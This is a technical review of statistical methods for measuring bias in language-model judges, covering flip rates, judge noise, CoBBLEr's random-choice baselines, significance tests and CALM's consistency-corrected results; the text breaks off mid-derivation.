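# Metrics and statistical design for measuring bias in language-model judges

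## What it means to measure a judge's bias

A language-model judge is a large language model that evaluates the output of other models. Developers use them to rank chatbots on leaderboards, to pick the best of several responses and to supply rewards in training, mostly because human raters are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. The study also reported a case in which GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, and preferred the GPT-3.5 answer as more detailed. When the answers swapped places, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's.

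Researchers have found that language-model judges' verdicts can change in response to padding, an emotional tone, a claim that most people prefer one answer, or citations to books that do not exist. Measuring such a bias means quantifying how much the verdict changes with the feature. The main complication is that judges also change their verdicts when the input stays the same.

### Pairwise and single-answer judging

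In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two responses and picks the better response, sometimes with the option of a tie. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave their judges a question roughly like this: a book costs $4, a magazine costs half as much, and a pen costs $1 less than the magazine, so what does the pen cost? Both responses correctly answer $1. The judge should pick the first, which works through the steps in plain sentences, over the second, which does the same sum in slang and addresses the reader as "dude".

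In single-answer grading, the judge sees one response alone and gives it a score. For example, it might give the slangy solution 6 out of 10. Zheng and colleagues point out that pairwise comparison scales poorly, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. They also note that single grades can miss small differences between two responses and may drift when the judge model changes. Most work on judge bias uses pairs, so the definitions below do too, though the logic carries over to scores.

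### The verdict as a random draw

A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next piece of text and then drawing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Given the same prompt, a judge can therefore choose the first response on one call and the second on the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines a judgment as a random output that depends on the question, the two responses, the prompt template and the settings. The judge thus has a probability $p_i$ of choosing one particular response on item $i$, rather than a fixed verdict, and a single call gives one draw.

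Leave ties aside. Two sendings of the same prompt agree if both choose that response, with probability $p_i^2$, or if both choose the other one, with probability $(1-p_i)^2$. They disagree with probability

$$1 - p_i^2 - (1-p_i)^2 = 2p_i(1-p_i).$$

At $p_i = 0.99$ this comes to about 2%, at 0.9 to 18%, and at 0.5 to 50%.

A judge's average rate of picking a candidate doesn't show how consistently it answers the same prompt. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) imagine two judges that each pick candidate A half of the time. The first tosses a fair coin on every prompt, while the second always picks A on half of the prompts and always picks B on the rest. When each prompt is sent twice, the first judge contradicts itself half of the time and the second never does.

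One might hope to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, where the model should always take the most probable continuation. It helps, but it does not finish the job. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, sent identical prompts ten times to four judges at temperature zero, with the model version fixed. On one benchmark Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari suspects the serving hardware, where rounding errors can depend on which other requests the machine is processing at that moment, but did not test the cause. Newer judges are not obviously steadier. When Lukassen and colleagues sent a set of mostly open-ended questions twice to five language models of 2026, the models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts. (Not all of the five accept a temperature setting.)

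The wavering is also very uneven across items. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts overall in Ayyagari's main run, but about 40% on the items where it wavered at all. Yagubyan ran 29 questions 50 times each, at the ordinary temperature of 1. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict every time on ten of them, but on eight others more than a fifth of its verdicts went against the majority. Most items seem to have a $p_i$ close to 0 or 1, with a minority of close calls producing nearly all the noise. But Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two responses from trial to trial, so order may explain some of the variation in that experiment.

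### Items, cues and flips

An *item* is one question together with the response or responses that the judge has to assess. A *cue* is a feature that should not affect the verdict, such as position, padding or a fake citation. A *perturbation* is a controlled change that adds or alters a cue in an item. A *version* is a perturbed prompt made from an item. One item can have several versions, such as one that cites an invented book and another that cites an invented web address. *Judge noise* is the variation in a judge's output across repeated runs of the same prompt.

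Let $y_i$ be the verdict on the original prompt of item $i$, $y'_i$ the verdict on a second sending of that prompt, and $\hat{y}_i$ the verdict on the perturbed prompt. With $n$ items and one version of each, the *flip rate* is the share of items whose verdict differs between the original and the perturbed prompt, and the *repeat flip rate* is the share whose verdict differs between the two identical sendings:

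$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i], \qquad \text{repeat flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[y'_i \neq y_i].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

A flip rate has no direction. A citation that wins over the judge on 20 items and puts it off on 20 others produces 40 flips, exactly as many as a citation that wins it over on 40. The *net shift* keeps the direction. It is the share of verdicts that move towards the response with the cue minus the share that move away from it:

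$$\text{net shift} = \frac{n_{\text{towards}} - n_{\text{away}}}{n}.$$

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the judge chooses the cued response on item $i$ before the cue is added, and $q_i$ the probability after. The net shift estimates the average of $q_i - p_i$ over the items. It can be zero even when the flip rate is large, as in the example with 20 flips in each direction, so neither number can replace the other.

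"Flip rate" has other meanings in the literature, and rates based on different definitions are not directly comparable. Yagubyan uses it for the share of repeated trials that go against the majority verdict on the same question. On an item with $p_i = 0.9$, that share is about 10%, while two runs disagree 18% of the time. Yagubyan reports a mean of 13.6% and interprets it as roughly one evaluation in seven changing on a re-run. That estimate is too low, because the chance that two runs disagree is never smaller than the minority share and is usually larger.

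### Error, noise and bias

People use "unreliable" for three different faults of a judge, and each calls for a different comparison.

| Fault | What the comparison sets side by side | Needs a correct label? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | the verdict and the correct label | yes |
| Noise | two verdicts on the identical prompt | no |
| Bias | verdicts with and without the cue | no |

The last column matters in practice because labels are often poor. Lukassen and colleagues took part of their items from public preference data, in which some of the rejected responses may be as good as the preferred ones. Such labeling errors distort a judge's measured accuracy but do not affect its flip rate, because the flip rate compares the judge's verdicts only with each other.

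A judge can be wrong without being biased or inconsistent, if it gives the same wrong verdict every time, whatever cues it sees. It can also be perfectly repeatable and badly biased. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports a control experiment with four small open models on 100 pairs of responses. Sending the same prompt again changed no verdicts for any model. Swapping the order of the responses changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts, depending on the model, and a check of repeatability alone would have missed this bias.

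The same bias can make a judge look more or less accurate, depending on which response it counts against. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The models were generally less likely to choose a response when it had a fake citation. The median model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse response and fell to 41% when it was on the better one.

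Less accurate judges also tend to be more biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse response is often superficially appealing. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.957 with the share of verdicts that changed when the two responses were swapped. This result comes from one data set and eight models, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The better judges were still biased; for example, MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger ones, changed 14.7% of its verdicts after the swap.

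Test suites are now designed to test for the three faults separately. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the RAND Corporation that rewrites a response so that the correct verdict changes (which a good judge should notice), sends exact duplicates, and separately alters layout, wording or length while keeping the content. But the scoring can still confuse one fault with another, because every test counts how often the judge matches a target label. When that target is the benchmark's own label, a judge that gives the same wrong score before and after a change of layout fails the layout test, even though the layout had no effect on it.

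Another sense of "bias", set aside here, is the gap between the share of answers that an imperfect judge marks as correct and the share that are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and correct for the gap with a sample of human labels. This gap differs from the effect of a cue, because a judge that ignores every cue can still misjudge a model's accuracy.

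### Why the item has to change under control

A judge that prefers the longer response in 70% of pairs may not be biased towards length. Longer responses often contain more of what the user asked for, so a judge that rewarded only completeness would show the same pattern. The correlation between length and verdict is not enough to distinguish a bias towards length from a preference for completeness, even with more pairs of the same kind.

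Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the problem precisely for reward models, which give a response a single numerical score and serve mainly in training. The naive method takes the average score of responses with some attribute and subtracts the average score of responses without it. The quantity of interest is the average of $R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))$, where $R$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, and $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are two responses that are identical except that only the first has the attribute. To show how much the two quantities can differ, they took film reviews and added typing errors only to those that began with a vowel. There is no reason for the first letter itself to affect the score, but the naive estimate showed a penalty for starting with a vowel, and the penalty grew with the number of typos. On real reward models, their corrected estimates of the effect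 of length were much smaller than the naive ones, and they suggest that the well-known length bias of these models may be mainly an artefact of the naive comparison.

Changing the item itself avoids this problem. The question, the facts in the response, and whatever made the response good or bad all stay the same, so if the verdicts shift by more than noise can explain, the change caused the shift. Zheng and colleagues ran an early version of this test on 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information and put the rephrased version before the original, so that every point appeared twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. The design is still sound, although these models are now outdated.

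Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, adds the control that a length test needs. Some pairs set a response against a padded copy nearly three times as long, and others set a complete response against a truncated one. On the padded pairs, Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards the longer response and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly towards the shorter. On the truncated pairs all five judges picked the complete response at least 88% of the time. So a judge can dislike padding and still choose the longer response when the length carries content, which a raw correlation would have registered as a taste for length. (The study is small, and one of its summary statements, that every model leans towards the shorter response on padded pairs, contradicts its own figures.)

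The causal claim is weaker when the edit changes more than the feature being tested. Language models tend to change more than they are told to when they rewrite a response. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos when it was supposed to change only the opening letter, and they cancel such side effects by rewriting twice and comparing the two rewrites. Lukassen and colleagues have the same concern about emotional tone, because making a solution sound tearful or furious probably also makes it less clear. Appending a citation to an otherwise unchanged response is a cleaner edit, but the experiment still shows only that the citation changed the verdict. The experimenter must separately judge that it should not have, and one could argue that a judge is right to mark a response down for citing an implausible invented source.

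### An invented data set

The calculations here and later use invented numbers. A pairwise judge receives 400 items, each with a better and a worse response. It judges each item twice in its original form, with the identical prompt, and once with a fake citation added to the worse response, for a total of 1,200 verdicts.

| Verdicts compared | Items that differ, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| First original and second original | 24 |
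| First original and version with the citation | 56 |
| – of these, moved towards the cited response | 44 |
| – of these, moved away from it | 12 |

The repeat flip rate is $24/400 = 6\%$, and the flip rate is $56/400 = 14\%$. The net shift is $(44-12)/400 = 8$ percentage points towards the cited response.

Reporting the 14% as the effect of the citation would be a mistake. This judge changes 6% of its verdicts even without a citation, so some of the 56 items would presumably have flipped anyway. Chance alone could also account for the 12 items that moved away, so they don't show that the citation had the opposite effect on them.

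## CoBBLEr: bias rates compared with random choice

A bias rate needs a baseline. In the invented data set above, the baseline was the judge's own repeat flip rate. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early benchmark for judge bias called CoBBLEr, short for Cognitive Bias Benchmark for LLMs as Evaluators. The paper measured how often each of six biases appeared in a judge's verdicts and called the judge biased if the rate was higher than random choice would produce. The models it tested are long obsolete, but random choice is still a tempting baseline, and it can misclassify judges in both directions.

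### How the benchmark works

Koo and colleagues took 50 questions, half from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and half from StrategyQA, a dataset of questions that need multi-step reasoning. Sixteen language models answered the questions and then acted as judges. With 15 models in the pool (one was added late), there were 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs of responses per question, or 5,250 in total. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, at temperature 1. The prompt gave it a reference answer, and it had to choose the more coherent of the two responses, labelled "System Star" and "System Square", with no option of a tie.

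Four of the biases are *implicit*, meaning they can appear without any misleading addition to the prompt. The other two are *induced* by an extra sentence about one of the responses.

| Bias | What the judge sees | What counts as biased | Rate for random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | the pair in both orders | picking the first response both times, or the last both times | 0.24 first, 0.25 last |
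| Compassion fade | the same, with real model names | as for order; the rates should match the order rates | 0.24 first, 0.25 last |
| Egocentric (self-preference) | pairs that include the judge's own response | preferring its own response | 0.24 |
| Salience (length) | the pairs from the order test | preferring the longer response | 0.5 |
| Bandwagon | "85% of people believe that System Star is better" | picking the response in the statistic | 0.25 |
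| Attentional (distraction) | an irrelevant sentence, such as one about System Star's taste in fruit | picking the response in the sentence | 0.25 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which Koo and colleagues replaced the judge with a random choice in each prompt and counted the results the same way. For order, the expected value is ¼, because a fair coin picks the first response in both prompts with probability ½ × ½. Koo and colleagues describe the threshold as a "litmus test" that separates a pattern from random selection.

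### The results

The headline was that about 40% of all comparisons showed bias. The rates varied enormously between judges, as a selection shows.

| Judge | First | Last | Own response | Longer | Bandwagon | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ChatGPT | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
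| Vicuna 13B | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Baize 7B | 0.0 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.42 | 0.0 | 0.01 |

Baize, a small open chatbot, picked the last response in almost every pair. ChatGPT followed the made-up majority opinion in 86% of pairs, and GPT-4 apparently never did. Koo and colleagues also gave a sample of the pairs to human workers, who followed the majority in 47% of cases.

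One way to reproduce the headline figure is to add each judge's first and last rates together, which leaves seven rates per judge, and then average over all 16 judges. This gives 41%, compared with 35% for random choice. Most of the headline figure is therefore what random choice would produce, and the individual rates are more interesting.

### What an unaffected judge would score

Koo and colleagues mistakenly expected an unbiased judge to pick the response named in the bandwagon or distraction sentence about 25% of the time. The error is easiest to see in the bandwagon test.

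Suppose that a judge ignores the statistic and prefers response A to response B with probability $p$. It sees the pair twice, and the statistic favours A in one prompt and B in the other. It goes along with the statistic both times if it happens to choose A in the first prompt and B in the second, which has probability

$$p(1-p).$$

A judge that always prefers the same response has $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ and scores 0, a judge with $p = 0.9$ scores 0.09, and a judge that guesses has $p = 0.5$ and scores 0.25, the maximum. An unaffected judge can therefore score from 0 to 0.25, depending on how noisy it is. The correct baseline is half of the judge's repeat flip rate, since two identical prompts produce different verdicts with probability $2p(1-p)$.

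This assumes that a pair counts only if the judge follows the statistic in both prompts. The later version of the paper describes the rule more loosely, counting the judge as influenced if it chooses the response in the statistic. If that applied to each prompt separately, random choice would score 0.5. So would a judge that chose the same response both times, because the statistic favours that response in one of the two prompts. Only the stricter rule gives the published threshold of 0.25. In the first version, Koo and colleagues do describe prompting the judge twice for each pair, with the statistic favouring each response in turn. In their human study, they also gave each worker 30 prompts made from 15 pairs and divided the number of biased pairs by 15.

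Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) re-ran CoBBLEr on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* and wrote the strict rule as a formula. They also gave the correct reference points, which are 0 for a judge that the cue does not affect (strictly, only if the judge has no noise) and 0.25 for random responses. GPT-4's bandwagon score was 0.214, which is a pass by CoBBLEr's threshold. But GPT-4 can hardly have been guessing, because it followed the distraction sentence in both prompts on only 0.7% of pairs, and guessing would have given 25%. Most of the 0.214 therefore looks like a real effect of the fake majority. It is not clear why Koo and colleagues found 0.0 for GPT-4, but the fake majority was 80% in one study and 85% in the other, and the model versions may also have differed.

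A score of 0.0 does not mean that the cue had no effect, because a judge that always votes against the stated majority also scores 0. CoBBLEr's control experiment probably contains an example. When Koo and colleagues changed the sentence to say that 0% of people preferred the response, ChatGPT's score fell from 0.86 to 0.0. Given how strongly ChatGPT had responded to the original statistic, it is much more likely to have treated the new one as evidence against the response than to have ignored it.

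Vicuna's score, by contrast, barely changed under the same control, from 0.81 to 0.79. Koo and colleagues suggest that the phrase about what people believe affected Vicuna's choices and the number did not. But Vicuna also scored 0.78 in the distraction test, where the added sentences were about fruit and football, so it seems to have simply picked whichever system the extra sentence mentioned. If so, the 0.81 reflects a real bias, but calling it a bandwagon effect misidentifies the cause.

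Also counting how often the judge chooses *against* the statistic both times would resolve the ambiguity of 0.0. For a judge that ignores the cue, the probability of this is also $p(1-p)$, so noise adds equally to both counts, and subtracting one from the other leaves the net effect of the cue. Both counts still come only from prompts that contain a cue, so they do not show which response the judge would have chosen without it.

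The same reasoning applies to order bias. GPT-4 picked the response shown first in both orders on 17% of pairs, which is below the 24% threshold, so it passes the test. But it picked the response shown last in both orders on only 6% of pairs. Noise alone would make the two rates equal, so GPT-4 favoured the first position.

For compassion fade, Koo and colleagues used a better baseline: the judge's own behaviour with anonymous labels. GPT-4's order rates rose from 0.17 and 0.06 to 0.46 and 0.33 when it saw real model names. This comparison is still coarse, because the overall rates could stay the same while many individual verdicts changed. But Sumita and colleagues found almost no difference for GPT-4, with rates of 0.062 and 0.090 for anonymous labels and 0.062 and 0.073 for real names.

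### The significance test

In an appendix, Koo and colleagues test whether each judge's order rates differ from the random baseline. They use a two-sample Z test of proportions, which divides the difference between two rates by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p}_R - \hat{p}_J}{\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_R} + \frac{1}{n_J}\right)}}.$$

Here $\hat{p}_J$ is the judge's rate, $\hat{p}_R$ the rate for random choice, $\bar{p}$ the two rates pooled, and $n_J$ and $n_R$ the numbers of pairs. Values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. For ChatGPT's preference for the first response, rates of 0.38 and 0.24 with 5,250 pairs each give about −15.5, close to the published −15.61. For Baize's preference for the last response, the published value is −71.53. Almost every result is significant, which Koo and colleagues partly attribute to their large sample.

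A judge can get a significant result in this test without being biased. GPT-4's z-score for the first position is 8.45, which is positive because GPT-4 showed the pattern less often than random choice would. A judge whose verdicts never depended on the order would have a z-score of about 38, while a judge that guessed every time would show no significant difference from the baseline. Koo and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a judge with two non-significant results might be unbiased or might be choosing at random.

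The z-scores are also too large. The formula treats the 5,250 pairs as independent observations, but they come from only 50 questions. Each response appears in 14 pairs, and all 105 pairs for a question share the same subject and reference answer. If a question produces mostly weak or similar responses, a judge may choose by position in many of that question's pairs. The 105 verdicts then provide much less information than verdicts on 105 separate questions would.

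An extreme case shows how much this could matter. If all the pairs for a question always gave the same result, there would in effect be only 50 observations. The standard error of GPT-4's 17% would be $\sqrt{0.17 \times 0.83 / 50}$, or about 5 percentage points, and its distance from 24% would no longer be significant (z of about 1.3). Baize's rate of 95% would still be far above the threshold. The truth lies somewhere between 50 and 5,250 observations, and finding out where requires a correction for clustered data, which the discussion of sample size takes up. (A smaller flaw works in the opposite direction. The baseline comes from a simulation and so adds sampling error of its own, although the exact rate for a coin is simply 0.25.)

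### Length and self-preference without a controlled change

The order, bandwagon and distraction tests change the prompt and keep the responses the same, but the length and self-preference rates involve no such change. Koo and colleagues used the verdicts from the order test to count how often the longer response won and how often the judge's own response won. As with the raw length correlations discussed earlier, longer responses may win because they are better, and so may the judge's own. Koo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that GPT-4 would naturally write better responses than a model such as Koala.

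CoBBLEr offers several replies. One is that order bias takes priority, so a pair does not count towards length bias or self-preference if the judge changes its verdict when the responses swap places. This removes pairs decided by position, but it does not control for differences in quality. It may even increase the influence of quality, because the remaining pairs probably differ clearly in quality.

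The rule also makes the biases depend on each other. Baize picked the last response both times in 95% of pairs, which left few pairs in which it could prefer its own response, and its self-preference rate was 0.02. When GPT-4 saw real model names, its verdicts followed position in 79% of pairs and its self-preference rate dropped from 0.78 to 0.06. Koo and colleagues suggest that the rate dropped because position bias left fewer pairs in which GPT-4 could prefer its own response. The drop therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 favored its own responses less when it could see which model wrote each one.

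Another reply relies on BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar a text is to a reference answer. All the models' responses scored between about 0.81 and 0.86, from which Koo and colleagues conclude that the two biases most likely do not depend on quality. This evidence is weak because the pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models, and a metric that hardly distinguishes them probably misses the differences that matter to a judge. Similarity to one reference answer is also not the same as quality.

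CoBBLEr also reports the length rates separately for responses from large and small models. GPT-4 preferred the longer response 71% of the time among large models' responses and 46% among small models', and ChatGPT's rates were 84% and 56%. CoBBLEr calls these differences small, but a general preference for length should not depend so much on which model wrote the response. The pattern would make sense if the extra text in large models' responses usually contained something useful and the extra text in small models' responses was often rambling.

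CoBBLEr argues that if several judges each prefer their own responses from the same pool, they disagree about which are best, and that this disagreement points to self-preference bias. But GPT-4 preferred its own responses in 78% of their comparisons, and ChatGPT preferred its own in 58%. Both judges can be right if GPT-4's responses were the best and ChatGPT's were better than most. They contradict each other only if each prefers its own response when the two are compared directly. CoBBLEr's data would allow a better test, which is to check whether GPT-4 prefers its own responses more often than the other judges prefer them over the same rivals.

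The threshold is misleading here too. A threshold of 0.24 implies that the judge's own response has to win in both orders to count. A fair and consistent judge whose responses are of average quality would win half of its comparisons in both orders and score 0.5, about twice the threshold for bias.

Sumita and colleagues ran a controlled test of self-preference by adding the label "(You)" to each response in turn. GPT-4 chose the labelled response both times in 2.5% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 did so in 7.6%. These figures cannot replace the 78%, since a judge might ignore the label and still favour its own style. But they show that telling GPT-4 that a response was its own had little effect on its choice.

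Observational measures of length bias are still in use. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges, including frontier models from early 2026, on 2,391 pairs of responses from MT-Bench. They measured length bias as the Pearson correlation between the verdict and the difference in length within each pair. Unlike CoBBLEr's rate, this correlation accounts for how much longer one response is. It was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially, but warn that they used only one prompt template.

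A correlation near zero cannot rule out a length bias, because a dislike of padding could cancel out a justified preference for fuller answers. The values are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, the sampling error of a correlation is about 0.02, so even judges with no length bias should produce some values well above 0.011. The judges all saw the same pairs, which makes similar results more likely, but the calculation may also be shrinking the values towards zero, for example by pooling both orders without reversing the sign of the length difference. A test with padded copies of the same response, like those of Zheng and colleagues and Soumik, would be more convincing.

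### Invalid answers and ties

Some of CoBBLEr's judges often failed to name a winner. LLaMA gave a valid answer to 14% of prompts on average and to 3% in the bandwagon test, while Koala and OLMo averaged about 25%. Koo and colleagues discarded the invalid answers, so LLaMA's bandwagon score of 0.0 is based on roughly 300 of 10,500 prompts, and even fewer complete pairs. Those prompts are unlikely to be a random sample, since whatever made them easier to answer could also have affected the verdict.

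Discarding invalid answers can make a useless judge look fair. The first version of the benchmark included DollyV2, an open model that scored 0.0 on every bias. Koo and colleagues intended to name the judge with the lowest rates as the least biased, and DollyV2 would have qualified. They attributed its scores to its low share of valid answers, and the later version of the benchmark omits the model.

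The cue can also cause invalid answers. CoBBLEr's definition of distraction includes a significant drop in valid answers, but the published score leaves this out. In the re-run by Sumita and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had a distraction score of 0.001, but only 71% of its answers had the required format. They attribute the failures to the distracting sentence. When they also accepted answers that named a winner in the wrong format, every answer became valid and the score rose only to 0.004, so the sentence had affected the format far more than the choice of winner.

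Allowing ties creates a similar problem. When Koo and colleagues added a tie option, Vicuna called 99% of pairs a tie and Alpaca 95%, and the order bias of both models fell to 0.0. Without that option, Alpaca had picked the last response both times in 82% of pairs. The bias may have remained, because a judge that almost never picks a winner leaves few verdicts from which to measure it.

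## Separating bias from judge noise

When the same comparison is repeated, most judges change their verdict much less often than a coin toss would, but some change it far more often than others. The baseline for a bias therefore has to be the repeat flip rate of the judge under test.

### How much judges waver

Yagubyan collected the most repeats per item. The study's 29 questions cover ten categories, from maths to ethics, and each has two good responses that differ more in style or approach than in quality. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each gave 50 verdicts per question, 2,900 in total. Single-answer scores and two side experiments bring the study to just over 10,000 judgments. The average minority share of 13.6% corresponds to a repeat flip rate between 14%, if every question were either unanimous or evenly split, and 24%, if every question had the same minority share.

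The highest minority share was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning question. A minority above half is possible because the judges could also declare a tie, and the most common verdict on that question got only 44% of the trials. By contrast, 14 of the 29 questions had an average minority share of 2.9%. The two judges were also inconsistent on different subjects. GPT-4o-mini's minority share was 0% on ethics and 39% on coding, while GPT-4.1-mini's was 27% and 22%. With only two to four questions per category, though, these differences may reflect the particular questions more than the subjects.

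The judges Ayyagari tested at temperature zero varied even more. Ten models answered 500 prompts from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2, two public benchmarks, and each judge compared every answer with a fixed reference answer ten times. The rates below are the shares of pairs of runs that disagree, which is how this report defines the repeat flip rate.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
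| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

In a pilot with 80 Arena-Hard prompts, Haiku changed 2.9% of its verdicts, over twenty times its rate in the main run. The pilot compared two Gemini models with each other, while the main run compared each answer with one from an old version of GPT-4. The pilot also let the judge write its verdict as free text, while the main run required a fixed field. Either difference might explain the gap.

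The repeat flip rate also depends on the items. When Lukassen and colleagues sent Claude Haiku 5.5 the same prompts twice, it changed 9.3% of its verdicts on open-ended questions and 0.8% on maths and science questions, where the worse response was deliberately unclear. A repeat flip rate from another study, or even from other items in the same study, is therefore a weak substitute for one measured on the items that carry the cue.

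### Why temperature zero is not enough

Ayyagari lists three possible reasons for the noise that remains at temperature zero, all from earlier work.

One possible reason is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 gives 101. A server that processes many requests together may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are. Another possible reason is that mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text through only a few of their sub-networks, and the choice can depend on what other users are sending at the same moment. Finally, the provider may run the model on several generations of hardware.

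These differences are tiny, and the most probable word usually stays the same. But if two words are almost tied, the other word can become the most probable, and everything the judge writes afterwards builds on it. A judge that explains itself before giving a verdict can then produce a different explanation and verdict.

Yagubyan found that setting the temperature to zero reduced the average minority share from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, whose verdicts still split evenly on one question. If Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses in this experiment, as in the main one, that even split might reflect position bias rather than noise, because a repeatable judge that always picked the first response would also produce it.

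Six of the eight typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on open-ended questions. This may be because such models write no text in which a small difference could grow. But that can't be the full explanation, because Solar Decide, another of the eight, changed almost 10% of its verdicts.

A repeat test can also make a judge look too steady, because some services store their answers and return the stored copy when the same prompt arrives again. Ayyagari did nothing to prevent this and notes that the true rates may therefore be higher. Haiku's repeat flip rate was 0.13%, so the service can't have stored every answer. Stored answers matter more for measuring bias than for measuring noise. They are returned only for identical prompts, so they lower the repeat flip rate but not the flip rate on perturbed prompts, which makes the cue's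 effect look larger than it is. Ayyagari suggests adding a meaningless random string to each prompt, which solves the problem as long as the judge ignores the string.

### Subtracting the repeat flip rate

In a leaderboard, random verdict changes in opposite directions largely cancel. Ayyagari found the same five models at the top in all ten runs, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts from run to run. A flip rate counts changes in both directions, so they add up instead of cancelling. Adding more items makes the flip rate more precise, but it still includes noise as well as bias.

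The obvious correction is to subtract the noise. Lukassen and colleagues call the result the *excess*:

$$\text{excess} = \text{flip rate} - \text{repeat flip rate} = \text{CR} - \text{RR}.$$

The consistency rate (CR) is one minus the repeat flip rate, and the robustness rate (RR) is one minus the flip rate. In the invented data set with the fake citation, the flip rate of 14% exceeds the repeat flip rate of 6% by 8 percentage points.

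The robustness and consistency rates both come from CALM, a benchmark that compares a judge's verdict on an original prompt with its verdict after a cue has been added. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran it on six judges at a temperature of 0.7 in *Justice or Prejudice?*. They plotted the two rates together but did not subtract one from the other. Subtracting them changes the results considerably for two of the judges on the benchmark's open-ended questions, where the repeat flip rate was 14.4% for GPT-4-Turbo and 8.5% for Claude 3.5.

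| Cue | GPT-4-Turbo: flip rate (%) | Excess (points) | Claude 3.5: flip rate (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed majority | 36.2 | 21.8 | 39.0 | 30.5 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 27.1 | 12.7 | 12.2 | 3.7 |
| Swapped order | 18.2 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 8.3 |
| Fake citation | 15.4 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| Identity note | 14.5 | 0.1 | 8.6 | 0.1 |
| Real model names | 14.2 | −0.2 | 12.5 | 4.0 |

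In CALM's "compassion fade" test, GPT-4-Turbo changed 14.2% of its verdicts when it saw real model names. It changed slightly more when it saw the identical prompt again, so the 14.2% is not evidence of bias. Telling it that a majority preferred one answer changed its verdicts about 22 percentage points more often than repeating the prompt did.

The results for identity notes, such as a note that one assistant is a refugee, show how the raw rates can mislead someone choosing a judge. Ye and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 as relatively impartial here and recommend judges that are less sensitive to such notes. Claude 3.5 changed fewer verdicts than GPT-4-Turbo, but judge noise accounts for the whole difference.

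These figures are approximate, because CALM has only one consistency rate per data set. The tests for order, model names and irrelevant sentences use all 439 open-ended questions, and the other three use 150 of them. If those 150 include unusually many close calls, the subtraction removes too little noise. Lukassen and colleagues, who re-ran CALM in 2026, avoid this mismatch by computing a separate consistency rate for each test, on the same items and with the same weights. GPT-4-Turbo's 1-point excess for fake citations is also indistinguishable from zero, because the standard error of a 15% flip rate on 150 items is about 3 points.

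Correcting for judge noise hardly matters when the judge is consistent. GPT-4-Turbo changed only 1% of its verdicts when CALM's maths and science questions were repeated, so nearly all of its 34.7% flip rate for emotional tone remains after the correction.

### What the excess estimates

As before, $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the judge chooses the cued response on an item without and with the cue. Assume that separate calls are independent draws and leave ties aside. The original and the perturbed verdict differ with probability $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$, and two original verdicts differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. The item's expected excess is therefore

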